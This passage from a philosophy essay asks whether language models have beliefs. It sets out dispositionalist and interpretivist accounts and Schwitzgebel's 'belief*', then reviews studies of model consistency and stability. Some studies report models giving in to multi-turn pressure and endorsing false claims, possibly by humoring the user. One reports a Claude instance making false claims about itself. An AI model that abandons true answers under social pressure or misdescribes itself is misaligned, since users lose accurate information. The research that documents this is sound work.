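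A dispositionalist should prefer this to Weatherson's proposal, since it resembles an excused deviation. Schwitzgebel also says that someone with modest confidence may refuse to assert something if the penalty for error is large. On this account, the child was already disposed to pass at high stakes before she reached the final, and reaching it only triggered the disposition.

The subject's-stakes reading can't explain the Pilgrims example. Ruiz and Hale are talking about the same child at the same time, so her stakes are the same for both. On this reading, if they give opposite verdicts, they disagree and at least one of them is wrong. Hale can report Ruiz's claim in her own words, and other people's indifference doesn't affect whether it is true unless it changes what the child has at stake. The child may also be quite sure of the date, even though she has no idea who the Pilgrims were.

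### The priest and the deacon

Devin Sanchez Curry is much more willing to let belief depend on the ascriber. He defends interpretivism, the view that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. In *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), he describes a Catholic parishioner who says at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but who attends Mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The deacon thinks she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest thinks she believes in it but has some difficulties with it, because he considers thoughtful participation in the life of the church the surest sign of belief. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels.

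Curry concludes that the priest and the deacon may both be right. The woman believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model, or conception, of what such a believer is like, but not relative to the deacon's. She also has a belief relative to her own model, which needn't agree with either of theirs. Curry compares this with color. A raspberry might be a dull red relative to a person's eyes and a brighter color relative to a black bear's, without either misperceiving it.

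Unlike Graff's theory, this one makes belief depend on the ascriber's model and not directly on what the ascriber wants. The priest's model may well be better for counseling the parishioner, but Curry says that this gives the deacon a reason to change his model without making his present verdict false. If he did change it, he would then be right to say that she believes, and his earlier denial would still have been correct when he made it, though nothing about her had changed.

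Other interpretivists try to avoid this result by choosing one standard for everyone. Donald Davidson favored the interpretation that makes a person most intelligible, Daniel Dennett the one that best predicts what the person will do, and Bruno Mölder the one that fits the community's norms. Schwitzgebel defaults to the judgment of well-educated English speakers, which is closest to Mölder's proposal. Curry replies that people ascribe beliefs for many purposes, including to judge and influence one another, and that their models differ between and within cultures. A community standard can pressure the deacon to conform, but in Curry's view it doesn't settle what the parishioner believes relative to the deacon.

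Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, argues that ascribers can still be wrong about what someone believes. In Curry's example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia, who concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. But on Nadia's own model, someone with that belief also refuses meat when alone, and George doesn't, so she is mistaken about him. This argument seems entirely successful, because belief depends on the model an ascriber has, whether or not the ascriber applies it correctly or at all.

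So Curry can say that the child would have believed that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 even if nobody had taken an interest in her, provided that somebody had a suitable model. But on his view, she would have had no beliefs if there had been no interpreters at all. Many people find that hard to accept, since early humans presumably had beliefs before anyone could interpret them. Curry replies that we use our own models when we imagine early humans. If we set those models aside, he says, we can just as easily imagine that early humans had only dispositions.

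The reply is a large concession, because if our models can make prehistoric people believers, then people can have beliefs before any interpreters exist. Even if we set our models aside, early humans still search for water where they last found it and are surprised when the stream has dried up, and it is hard to see what more belief would require, other than someone to ascribe it.

### What holds the dispositions together

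Curry's best argument, in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023), begins with the word "appropriate" and doesn't depend on such cases. If believing something means having the appropriate dispositions, a dispositionalist needs a principled explanation of which dispositions go with which belief, what unites them into one pattern, and why that pattern is a belief at all. That explanation must also allow people with quite different dispositions to share a belief.

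Curry considers three answers to the question of what makes the dispositions that go with a belief belong together. The first is that a single inner state produces them all. Curry argues that belief would then simply be that state, and dispositionalism would become a deep theory. The second is that the dispositions serve a purpose for which evolution or development selected them. Curry objects that this makes past events part of what somebody now believes, which he considers at least as extravagant as interpretivism. The remaining answer, he says, is that people's models of one another group the dispositions together. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are models of this kind, so Curry thinks Schwitzgebel is already an interpretivist.

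Curry compares belief with nutrition. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Likewise, without interpreters, people would have the same dispositions, but there would be no reason to pick out some of them as a belief.

Curry was answering Krzysztof Poslajko, who thinks that dispositionalists don't need interpreters. Poslajko accepts that people may well ascribe beliefs by comparing others with a mental model, but says this doesn't settle what beliefs are. Someone who thinks beliefs are sentences in a belief box could regard the models as rough estimates of its contents, and someone who thinks beliefs are fictions could regard the models as useful devices for getting along with people.

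The relative truth of belief ascriptions also does not imply that interpreters constitute beliefs. Poslajko points to a theory on which the truth of some statements about time is relative to the context in which somebody assesses them. One can accept that theory without thinking that the assessors bring about the events described. He also rejects the comparison with nutrition. Anyone who understands the word "nutritious" can see that nothing would be nutritious without creatures to nourish, but it is far from obvious that there would be no beliefs without interpreters.

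Poslajko prefers the simpler view that, in cases like the parishioner's, neither "she believes" nor "she doesn't" is objectively true or false, and the priest and the deacon are each justified in speaking in line with their own models. This is close to what Schwitzgebel says about in-between cases. Poslajko concedes that dispositionalists have more work to do, partly because people can share a belief but behave very differently. For example, one racist may be paternalistic and another crass and hateful.

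Poslajko is right that the parable doesn't show that interpreters constitute beliefs. But Curry can fairly reply that he hasn't given another principle for grouping the dispositions, and calling hard cases indeterminate doesn't provide one.

A dispositionalist could look for the principle in what a person believes. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that someone believes something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Curry calls this a fine first description but too imprecise to pick out particular dispositions or deal with in-between cases. Yet he relies on something similar. He asks why a priest's model of believing in the resurrection would not be a model of belief if it included supporting the Alabama Crimson Tide, a college football team. Part of his answer is that models of belief work best when they group dispositions that would fulfill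 a person's goals if the world were as the person takes it to be. Dispositionalists could adopt that condition without mentioning models. It explains why looking in the fridge belongs with believing that there is beer in it, and why supporting a football team doesn't belong with believing in the resurrection. But it doesn't obviously cover surprise at an empty shelf, which may serve no goal, and it leaves open how many of the dispositions a believer needs.

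Another option is that stereotypes select dispositions without creating beliefs. Suppose officials make a nature reserve of all the land within five miles of a summit. Ten miles might have done as well, but the trees inside the line were within five miles of the summit before anyone chose the distance. Similarly, what people associate with a belief may settle which dispositions "believes" refers to, but someone could have had those dispositions even if nobody had ever thought of grouping them. Curry would object that interpreters also provide "the metaphysical glue" that makes the dispositions a belief. But it isn't clear why dispositions need glue to match a stereotype, since the trees need none to be within five miles of the summit.

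This seems the better option for Schwitzgebel. It fits the content reading, and it lets him say that the child would have been just as she is if nobody had cared about her, the quiz or the play. But he has to give up any hope that belief has natural boundaries. A community with different stereotypes would use its word for belief to pick out different dispositions, without necessarily being mistaken. Schwitzgebel probably wouldn't mind, since he thinks asking which account of belief is the real metaphysical truth makes no more sense than asking whether the ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

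## Whether the standard should change for language models

If people's associations determine which dispositions "believes" refers to, people could come to associate different dispositions with the word when they apply it to language models. The stereotypes in Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper are meant for human beings. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge can walk to it, hand a guest a beer and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. A system that only takes in and produces text can't do the first two, and nobody knows whether it feels anything.

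Schwitzgebel concludes that, on the full account, something with no conscious experiences could at best be an in-between believer. A chatbot that had none would then be in Geraldine's position, even if it answered every question about Paris correctly.

Schwitzgebel uses unusual cases to argue that experience matters to belief. Suppose someone calls plaid dungarees hideous and refuses to wear them, but on seeing them feels delight, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that this person believes dungarees are hideous. He expects people's intuitions to diverge if there were no experience at all. A chatbot without experience has neither the delight nor the trumpet sound, so these cases don't count against its having beliefs. His other argument, that we care about what people privately think and feel, holds for friends, but someone planning a trip with a chatbot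 may only want to know what it will say next.

Bodily action raises a separate difficulty. Schwitzgebel notes that if believing requires being disposed to act with a body in the world we share, a purely text-based model could never believe anything, but it might if dispositions to use language are enough. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says the word "belief" applies most naturally to embodied creatures, which change their behavior when they find things out. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks we can use the word less cautiously as designers add sight and other abilities. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that ChatGPT and Claude already analyze images, search the web and operate other software. A text-only system is a useful test case because it has so little besides language.

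### Belief*

Schwitzgebel's own proposal is to introduce a new term, belief*, for a state defined like belief but without any requirement of conscious experience. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioral dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can define by their connections to behavior. He suggests that a language model believes* a proposition P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly;
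- it frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of P, or denies something that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the truth of what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

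A printed list of capitals gives the right answer about Paris every time, but it lacks most of the other dispositions listed here. If a user asks for a week in France that avoids the capital, a model that believes* that Paris is the capital should leave Paris out, even though the user hasn't named it. If the user adds that an embassy is in the capital, the model should conclude that the embassy is in Paris and use this when planning a walking route. It shouldn't include Paris in a list of French cities that have never been a capital, or change its answer to Lyon because the user sounds annoyed. But it should be ready to change its answer if it receives a credible report that the government has moved.

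Words such as "consistently", "rarely" and "commonly" don't set numerical thresholds, and Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage. He says a belief* ascription only has to be good enough, in the relevant respects, "for the purposes at hand". This again raises the question of whose purposes count. Two of the conditions also mention the model's other beliefs*, so nobody can fully test a single belief* by itself, and the same is true of Joe's beliefs.

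The list should also cover excuses. If a user asks for a story narrated by a boy who thinks Lyon is the capital, a model may deny P for several pages. Schwitzgebel excuses a method actor who is preparing to play a lover of plaid dungarees, and the same excuse seems to apply to the model. We can check the actor's dispositions once the performance is over. It is less clear when to check a chatbot's if, as Marks and colleagues suggest, its ordinary helpful manner is also a character. The best time is probably when nobody has asked it to play a role.

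The pattern that makes up belief* can include bodily action as well as text. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot nursing assistant that has learned which drawer holds a patient's pills. If someone secretly moves them, the robot will still roll to the old drawer. It may say that the pills are supposed to be there, and then search or call for help. Belief* therefore leaves out bodily action only for systems without bodies, though it leaves out experience for every system.

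### Narrow belief, quasi-belief and graded belief

Other philosophers have tried to describe the states models have without first settling whether models are conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish narrow dispositionalism, which counts only behavioral and cognitive dispositions, from wide dispositionalism, which counts phenomenal ones too. Schwitzgebel's account is wide, whereas Marcus's is narrow because it holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so.

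Their main example is a language agent, which is a language model inside a larger program that records observations, goals and plans as sentences and feeds them back to the model. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents, asked what activities they wanted, and used their answers in its plans. On narrow dispositionalism, an agent like this has beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's view, it is a borderline believer if it has the right behavior and inferences but no experiences.

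Schwitzgebel's belief* is very close to what a narrow dispositionalist calls belief in a chatbot, but the two accounts also differ about people. On a narrow account, Joe's feeling of surprise at the empty shelf usually accompanies his belief but isn't part of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend this view by imagining that an advanced alien species contacts us. They think we could know that the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. If belief required consciousness, being unsure whether the aliens were conscious should also make us unsure whether they had beliefs.

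That is a good argument against making experience strictly necessary for belief. Schwitzgebel can reply that we would know the aliens had most of the dispositions that go with believing, and would be unsure only whether they fully believed. The reply is consistent, but it sounds strained to say that aliens who are negotiating with us might only partly believe we are here.

Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" avoids this dispute. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer, whether or not the quasi-belief is a belief. Programmers can then discuss whether a coding assistant quasi-believes that a file exists without arguing about its mind. In a separate paper, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers suggests that researchers may need to design new categories of attitude for AI systems, and cites belief* as an example of a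 redesigned concept. Some of his categories are broad enough to include a thermostat, which he says plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

Such broad categories may suit Chalmers's project of explaining how AI systems work, but they won't help someone who wants to know how far a chatbot resembles Joe. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint about quasi-states. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, kept asking users about themselves, so we could say it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon feels language models differ from ELIZA in more than degree, and thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real ones. Belief* handles ELIZA better, because a program that mostly turns people's remarks into questions hardly ever draws a conclusion from what they tell it.

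Shevlin proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These might include how a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling it carries. Human beliefs vary in these ways. Religious convictions usually carry more feeling than a belief about where one's glasses are. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't seem to adjust their other beliefs to fit. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that delusions like this are halfway between belief and imagination.

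On this proposal, a language model would score well for combining information across subjects, unlike a chess computer, whose "beliefs" are only about the game. It would score worse for permanence, because it loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends. Shevlin's dimensions resemble Schwitzgebel's "multidimensional spectrum", but they describe belief in general, while a stereotype lists what goes with one particular belief. The dimensions are good for description but include no rule for when to say "it believes", and two people who weight them differently could still reach opposite verdicts, as with A and B.

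### One standard for people and models

We could also apply the human stereotype unchanged to everything, including language models. Then the sentence "Joe and the chatbot both believe that Paris is the capital of France" would attribute the same thing to both, and if the chatbot didn't match the stereotype, we could say exactly which dispositions it lacked.

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments seems to support this policy. Suppose your friend Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner structure, so philosophers say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks this word would be more useful than the other two, and that we would soon use it for everyone. A special word for belief-like states in AI could turn out to be just as pointless as "schmelieves".

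But Joe and a chatbot, unlike Trina and Jordan, don't share all their dispositions. The argument supports using a common word for whatever Joe and the chatbot share. To compare them, we need to apply the same standard to both, but it needn't be the full human one. Joe easily meets the conditions for believing* that Paris is the capital of France, so we can ask whether he and the chatbot both believe* it, and which of them meets the conditions more reliably.

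Belief* isn't simply a weaker kind of belief, though. The weather watchers, who have thoughts and experiences but can never act on them, count as believers on Schwitzgebel's account. But they seem unable to have beliefs*, because beliefs* are defined by behavior and they have none.

The full human standard also has practical disadvantages. If models feel nothing, then a model that answers consistently about Paris and one that gives a different answer every time both fall short of belief. Users care a great deal about this difference and would have to describe it some other way. If we don't know whether models feel anything, we can't fully apply the standard. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. He still keeps experience in the stereotype for "belief" and uses belief* for the comparisons people need to make in the meantime, which seems the right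 approach for now.

### What the aliens leave out

A looser standard would drop the dispositions that a model can't have. Schwitzgebel's example of the aliens from Beta Hydri doesn't clearly support this, because the aliens have feelings as well as behavior. He says that they value molybdenum over gold whatever they have inside them, but he also gives them a swelling feeling in their shoulders when they get what they have been striving for, which they translate as "the pleasure of success". They also trade, daydream, list prices and judge one another's bargains.

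The aliens match the human stereotype very well, with a shoulder sensation in place of whatever humans feel. They are a good reason not to require a brain like ours, but no reason to drop experience or action from the standard, because they have plenty of both.

Shevlin imagines aliens with industry, art and complicated social relationships, but perhaps nothing like our emotions, moods or bodily sensations. Shevlin argues that we could hardly make sense of what they do without attributing beliefs and desires to them. This example is better support for dropping particular feelings, such as surprise, from the standard. But Shevlin doesn't say that the aliens have no experiences at all, and their behavior is far richer than the output of a text-only system.

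The weather watchers lack behavior but have experiences, and Shevlin's aliens lack our feelings but have a civilization. Neither example covers an unfeeling text-only system, which lacks both bodily action and experience. Combining the two examples doesn't cover it either, because in each one what remains makes up for what is missing. The text-only system has only language and inference, and the dispute is over whether these are enough for belief.

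There is some reason to think inference matters more than feeling. Schwitzgebel observes that a belief stereotype includes what people think a believer *ought* to do, as well as what believers usually do. Someone who believes that the embassy is in the capital and that Paris is the capital, but can't work out where the embassy is, has reasoned badly. If someone learns that something they had counted on is false and feels no disappointment, that is odd, but it isn't a mistake in reasoning. Dropping disappointment from the standard would therefore lose much less than dropping inference, which people expect of any believer.

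### Paralysis and dogs

We can discount a missing disposition by excusing the subject or by removing the disposition from the stereotype for a whole class of subjects. If a paralyzed woman believes there is beer in the fridge, she won't walk over to get it. Walking to the fridge still belongs to the stereotype, but her paralysis excuses her, so she fully believes. Schwitzgebel suggests that we often use removal with dogs. When people say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, they ignore the part of the stereotype that involves saying so. He allows that we could instead treat the dog's silence as an excused deviation, but says that removal usually seems closer to what we do.

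Excusing a missing disposition lets the subject count as a believer by the ordinary standard, while removing that disposition from the stereotype lets the subject count only by a reduced one.

The test for stingy Joe, changing the circumstances to see whether the rest of the pattern comes back, also works for a text-only system. Suppose engineers connected a model that reliably states where the pills are to a robot. If the model steered the robot to the right drawer without retraining, its earlier inactivity would look a lot like paralysis. If it needed months of new training before it could use what it had been stating, it would be more like a dog taught to talk, because the training would have given it a disposition it used to lack. So whether a text-only system's inactivity is excused depends on the system, and engineers could test this.

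Experience is different, because nobody knows of an obstacle that engineers could remove to let a language model feel surprise. If models feel nothing, we have no grounds for excusing that lack, and can accommodate them only by taking feelings out of the stereotype.

Removing speech from the stereotype is harmless for dogs because, as Schwitzgebel writes, "since no one thinks dogs can talk, no one is misled." The same is largely true of removing bodily action for text-only systems, since few users think a chatbot could get up and fetch a beer. But many people are unsure whether chatbots are conscious. Shevlin cites a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient. If a speaker leaves experience out of the stereotype without saying so and says that a chatbot "believes" something,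 some listeners will take the claim to include experience. This is the best argument for the asterisk or a plain-English equivalent.

### Speech learned from speech

There is also an argument for being stricter with language models than with people, because developers train the models to reproduce text written by people who have beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same argument about consciousness. A language model learned to talk about mental states by imitating people who had them, whereas we don't suppose that an animal learned its pain behavior by imitating creatures in pain. The paper concludes that this gives us a specific reason to ask whether a model's underlying organization supports the states its behavior seems to express.

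Shevlin makes a similar point and separates it from the common complaint that a model is "just" predicting words or multiplying matrices. That complaint is weak because people can also be described completely at a lower level, in terms of neurons, and this doesn't rule out their having beliefs. The argument from training concerns how the behavior came about. If training on human text already explains why a model says it has feelings, we don't need to suppose that it has them. Models also make plainly false claims about themselves. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business, and it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

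The argument is weaker for a belief such as that Paris is the capital of France. Training explains why a model says this, but schooling explains why most people say it too, and a child who repeats what a teacher said can come to believe it. On Schwitzgebel's account, how a subject came to have its dispositions generally makes no difference to whether it believes something, so a model with the whole pattern of dispositions would generally count as believing even if it acquired them by imitation.

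How a model learned to speak can still affect what its speech is evidence of. Suppose that people who have the rest of the pattern for believing P assert P 95 percent of the time when asked, and people who lack it do so 5 percent of the time. If we start out thinking a person is equally likely to have or lack the rest, hearing them assert P raises the probability that they have it from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95 percent. Now suppose that models also assert P 95 percent of the time when they have the rest, but that their training makes them assert it 60 percent of the time when they lack it. Starting from the same 50 percent, a model's assertion raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 percent.

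These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same words can be good evidence about a person and poor evidence about a model. More tests can make up the difference. Suppose the model also passes a planning task that 90 percent of those with the rest of the pattern would pass, and only 10 percent of those without it. If the two results are otherwise independent, the probability rises to about 93 percent. So we should ask for more evidence before we say that a model believes* something, but the pattern we look for can stay the same.

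This solution doesn't work as well for belief in Schwitzgebel's full sense, which includes feelings such as surprise. How a model learned to talk doesn't matter much once we have tested directly whether it uses the fact about Paris in a plan, but we have no direct test for whether it feels surprise. We judge what other people feel partly by what they say and do, and training on human text makes that evidence weaker for models. *From cacophony to hierarchy* therefore has good reason to look beneath behavior for signs of consciousness. For belief*, looking inside a model can help researchers predict what it would do, but its actual dispositions still determine whether it has the belief*.

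### Dispositions that go together

Grouping dispositions under one word has to be useful, whichever dispositions we choose. It is useful for people because, as Schwitzgebel says, the parts of a belief stereotype tend to go together. If they didn't go together in language models, "believes*" would be a convenient label for a list of unrelated test results.

Suppose we test a model on 100 facts. For each one, we ask a direct question and then set a problem that requires the fact. The model answers 60 of the questions and solves 60 of the problems. If these are the same 60 facts, we can infer from a correct answer that the model can also use the fact, and it is helpful to say that the model believes* it. If the results are independent, we would expect the model to pass both tests on about 36 facts, exactly one on 48, and neither on 16. The chance of solving the problem would then be 60 percent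 whether or not the model answered the question correctly, so it would be better to report the two scores separately.

This condition limits how we can loosen the standard, because we can't assume that the dispositions left after we cross out beer, guests and surprise will go together in a model just because they do in people. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider it an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They think the answer depends largely on whether the models' outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that the models are pursuing goals.

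The stereotype may also need additions for language models. People usually express a belief in any language they speak well, so hardly anyone would think to list this as a separate part of the stereotype. The exceptions are special cases such as Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Pierre says in English that London is ugly but denies it in French, because he doesn't know that *Londres* is London. If models often gave different answers in English and French without any such explanation, a good stereotype for them would have to mention agreement between languages. It might also have to mention agreement between differently worded questions, or between the start and end of a long conversation. A stereotype designed for models could therefore include less about feelings than the human one and more about consistency.

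The same condition gives another reason to leave experience out of the working standard for models. People who say there is beer in the fridge are reliably surprised to find it empty, so it is useful for one word to cover both the statement and the surprise. Nobody has established that a model's consistent answers are accompanied by any experience. If researchers found a trustworthy sign of experience in models, and it appeared when the models' expectations failed, there would be a good case for adding surprise back to the standard.

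## How closely current language models match

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes said yes, sometimes said no, and sometimes wouldn't express a preference until he pressed it. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Claude sometimes gave the correct answer, cobalt, and sometimes a wrong one. One reply first named iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and ended by naming cobalt.

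Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* about either matter, though he thought they might well have one about Paris. He says the practical problem is to find where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. Researchers have since tested many more models on many more questions. But each study covers only part of the belief stereotype, and a model can match one part well and another badly.

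### Statements and decisions

Someone who says a patient is probably ill should be more willing to order a test than someone who says the patient is probably healthy. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models' decisions fit their statements in this way, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, social science, it read about an experiment and predicted which of two conditions had the higher average result.

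Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these set no terms for the decision, and the other 12 specified a minimum probability, how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other, or the points a bet could gain or lose. One bet, for example, gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. A model that always picks the option with the better expected result should therefore accept this bet for exactly the patients it would screen if told to screen when the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent.

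Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 responses to a case with a single number, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, that the player is a werewolf, or that the first condition had the higher result. They assume that the probabilities a model reports scatter around *z*, and that its chance of deciding "yes" rises with *z* like this:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β greater than 0

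The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds (a probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4). Each prompt has its own α and β, which determine how high *z* must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer and how sharply its probability changes around that point. If β is 2 and α is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds of "yes" are four times the square of the odds of *z*. When *z* is 1/3, its odds are 1/2, so the odds of "yes" are 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The chance of "yes" is 80 percent when *z* is 0.5 and 20 percent when *z* is 0.2.

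Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For each new case, they then inferred *z* from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions and predicting the reports. If a model's reports were unrelated to its decisions, neither prediction would beat guessing.

For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put responses in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the responses. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other responses together. The weaker models were more sensitive to wording. They often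 needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. This effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study.

This is the best evidence so far that what language models say matches what they choose, as it must if "believes*" is to be a useful word. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and many stated a probability threshold. A model could do well on those by estimating the probability and comparing it with the threshold, so they partly test arithmetic and instruction-following. The prompt that simply asked for a decision gives stronger evidence because it didn't tell the model to consider a probability.

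Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they tested only single-shot decisions, where the model chooses once and the exchange ends. They did not test whether a model that judged a patient likely to be ill would still take this into account twenty steps into planning the patient's care. An informed person would also be unsure about the cases they used, so the results are better evidence about confidence in an uncertain diagnosis than about a settled belief such as the one about Paris.

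### Pressure and evidence

A believer* should keep its answer unless it meets new evidence against it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models do this with five propositions that hardly anyone doubts: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The tests covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

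Each conversation began with the model rejecting a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The researchers then pressured the model over many turns with appeals to trust and general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, but they never offered evidence for the false claim. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted to being less than certain.

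All eight of the October models gave in, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the February models held out much longer and rejected appeals that had worked on their predecessors, but the researchers eventually got each of them to give in too.

These results show that models can fail, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave in even once. Suppose a model gave in on one run in ten, independently each time. The chance of at least one failure in five runs would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent, and the chance of at least one across all five propositions would be about 93 percent. So a fairly steady model and a very unsteady one could both be recorded as giving in.

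Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five propositions didn't function as core beliefs, the ones that many other beliefs depend on, in these conversations. They expect people to keep such beliefs even after losing an argument. Someone who can't answer a clever case for 2 + 2 = 5 will usually suspect a trick and go on believing that the answer is 4. The models that gave in didn't respond this way. They held their position while they had a reply and dropped it when they ran out of replies. The researchers say this result doesn't show that the models have no core beliefs.

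It is even weaker evidence that the models have no beliefs. Joe believes there is beer in the fridge, but this isn't a core belief, since he would drop it as soon as his housemate admitted to drinking the last one. The results do count somewhat against belief*, because Joe would be responding to evidence, and the models were given none in these conversations. It is hard to say how much they count without knowing how people would do in the same conversations, which Sokol and colleagues didn't test. Schwitzgebel warns against holding models to a standard of consistency that people don't meet, but he also cites work by the same three researchers to qualify his remark that models are very stable on common knowledge.

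A model that gives in may also just be humoring the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they admit that a model might play along without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, one model described how ships and sunsets would look on a flat Earth. Either a new believer or a good storyteller could do this. An unrelated task in the same conversation, such as planning the shortest flight from Chile to Australia, would help distinguish belief from storytelling.

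Stability matters less if a model ignores good evidence as well as bad. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false answers to factual questions and varied the source. For example, they told a model that the capital of France is New York, citing Encyclopedia Britannica in one prompt and an anonymous Reddit post in another. While the model reasoned, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its internal activity. They then subtracted the rate for "New York" from the rate for "Paris", so a positive score favors the true answer.

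The median score was 0.45 for Google's Gemma-3 27B and 0.61 for Meta's Llama-3 70B when the prompt contained no false claim. The scores fell to −0.22 and 0.27 with the Reddit post, and to −0.40 and 0.20 with the encyclopedia. The better source therefore had more effect on both models, as it would on a reasonable believer. But Gemma's score also fell to −0.35 when the prompt stated the false claim without a source, which is a large change for so little evidence.

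Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these internal representations beliefs, even when the model doesn't take them to be true. On Schwitzgebel's account, they are at most part of what explains a model's dispositions. They seem to be an important part, because the researchers could steer the final answer toward one of the two representations in 67 to 85 percent of cases by artificially strengthening it.

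### Stability and confidence

A model can be equally confident of two claims but give one up far more easily. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with the claims that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If a model gives both the same high probability but also rates it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, the claim about Oslo is more fragile, although the model's confidence in it doesn't show this.

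Their measure takes a statement P that the model believes, and every other statement *x* in the test set that the model doesn't reject. It then works out how probable P is for the model given each *x*, and counts how often this stays above a threshold *t*:

stability of P = (number of *x* for which Pr(P given *x*) > *t*) / (number of *x*)

Suppose there are 100 such statements. If the claim about Paris stays above the threshold given 95 of them and the claim about Oslo given only 60, their stabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, even if the model is 90 percent confident of each. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief must remain probable given anything the believer doesn't rule out. A claim fails Leitgeb's test if a single statement lowers its probability to the threshold or below, while the new measure gives it a degree of stability.

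Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to distinguish true, false and made-up statements. They tested 12 open models, most of them from 2024. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for statements about city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for what drugs treat. Confidence typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models, so the remaining variation wasn't just noise.

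To see whether their measure of stability predicts behavior, Dies and colleagues paired statements of which a model was about equally confident and challenged the model three times on each. The model's confidence in the less stable statement moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. They also counted movement in either direction, so a model that became surer of its answer scored the same as one that began to doubt it. Stability seems to be a real property that confidence doesn't capture, but so far it is a weak guide to whether a particular model will hold on to a particular fact. It also isn't always desirable, since a false belief that survived every correction would be very stable.

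### Facts that researchers implant

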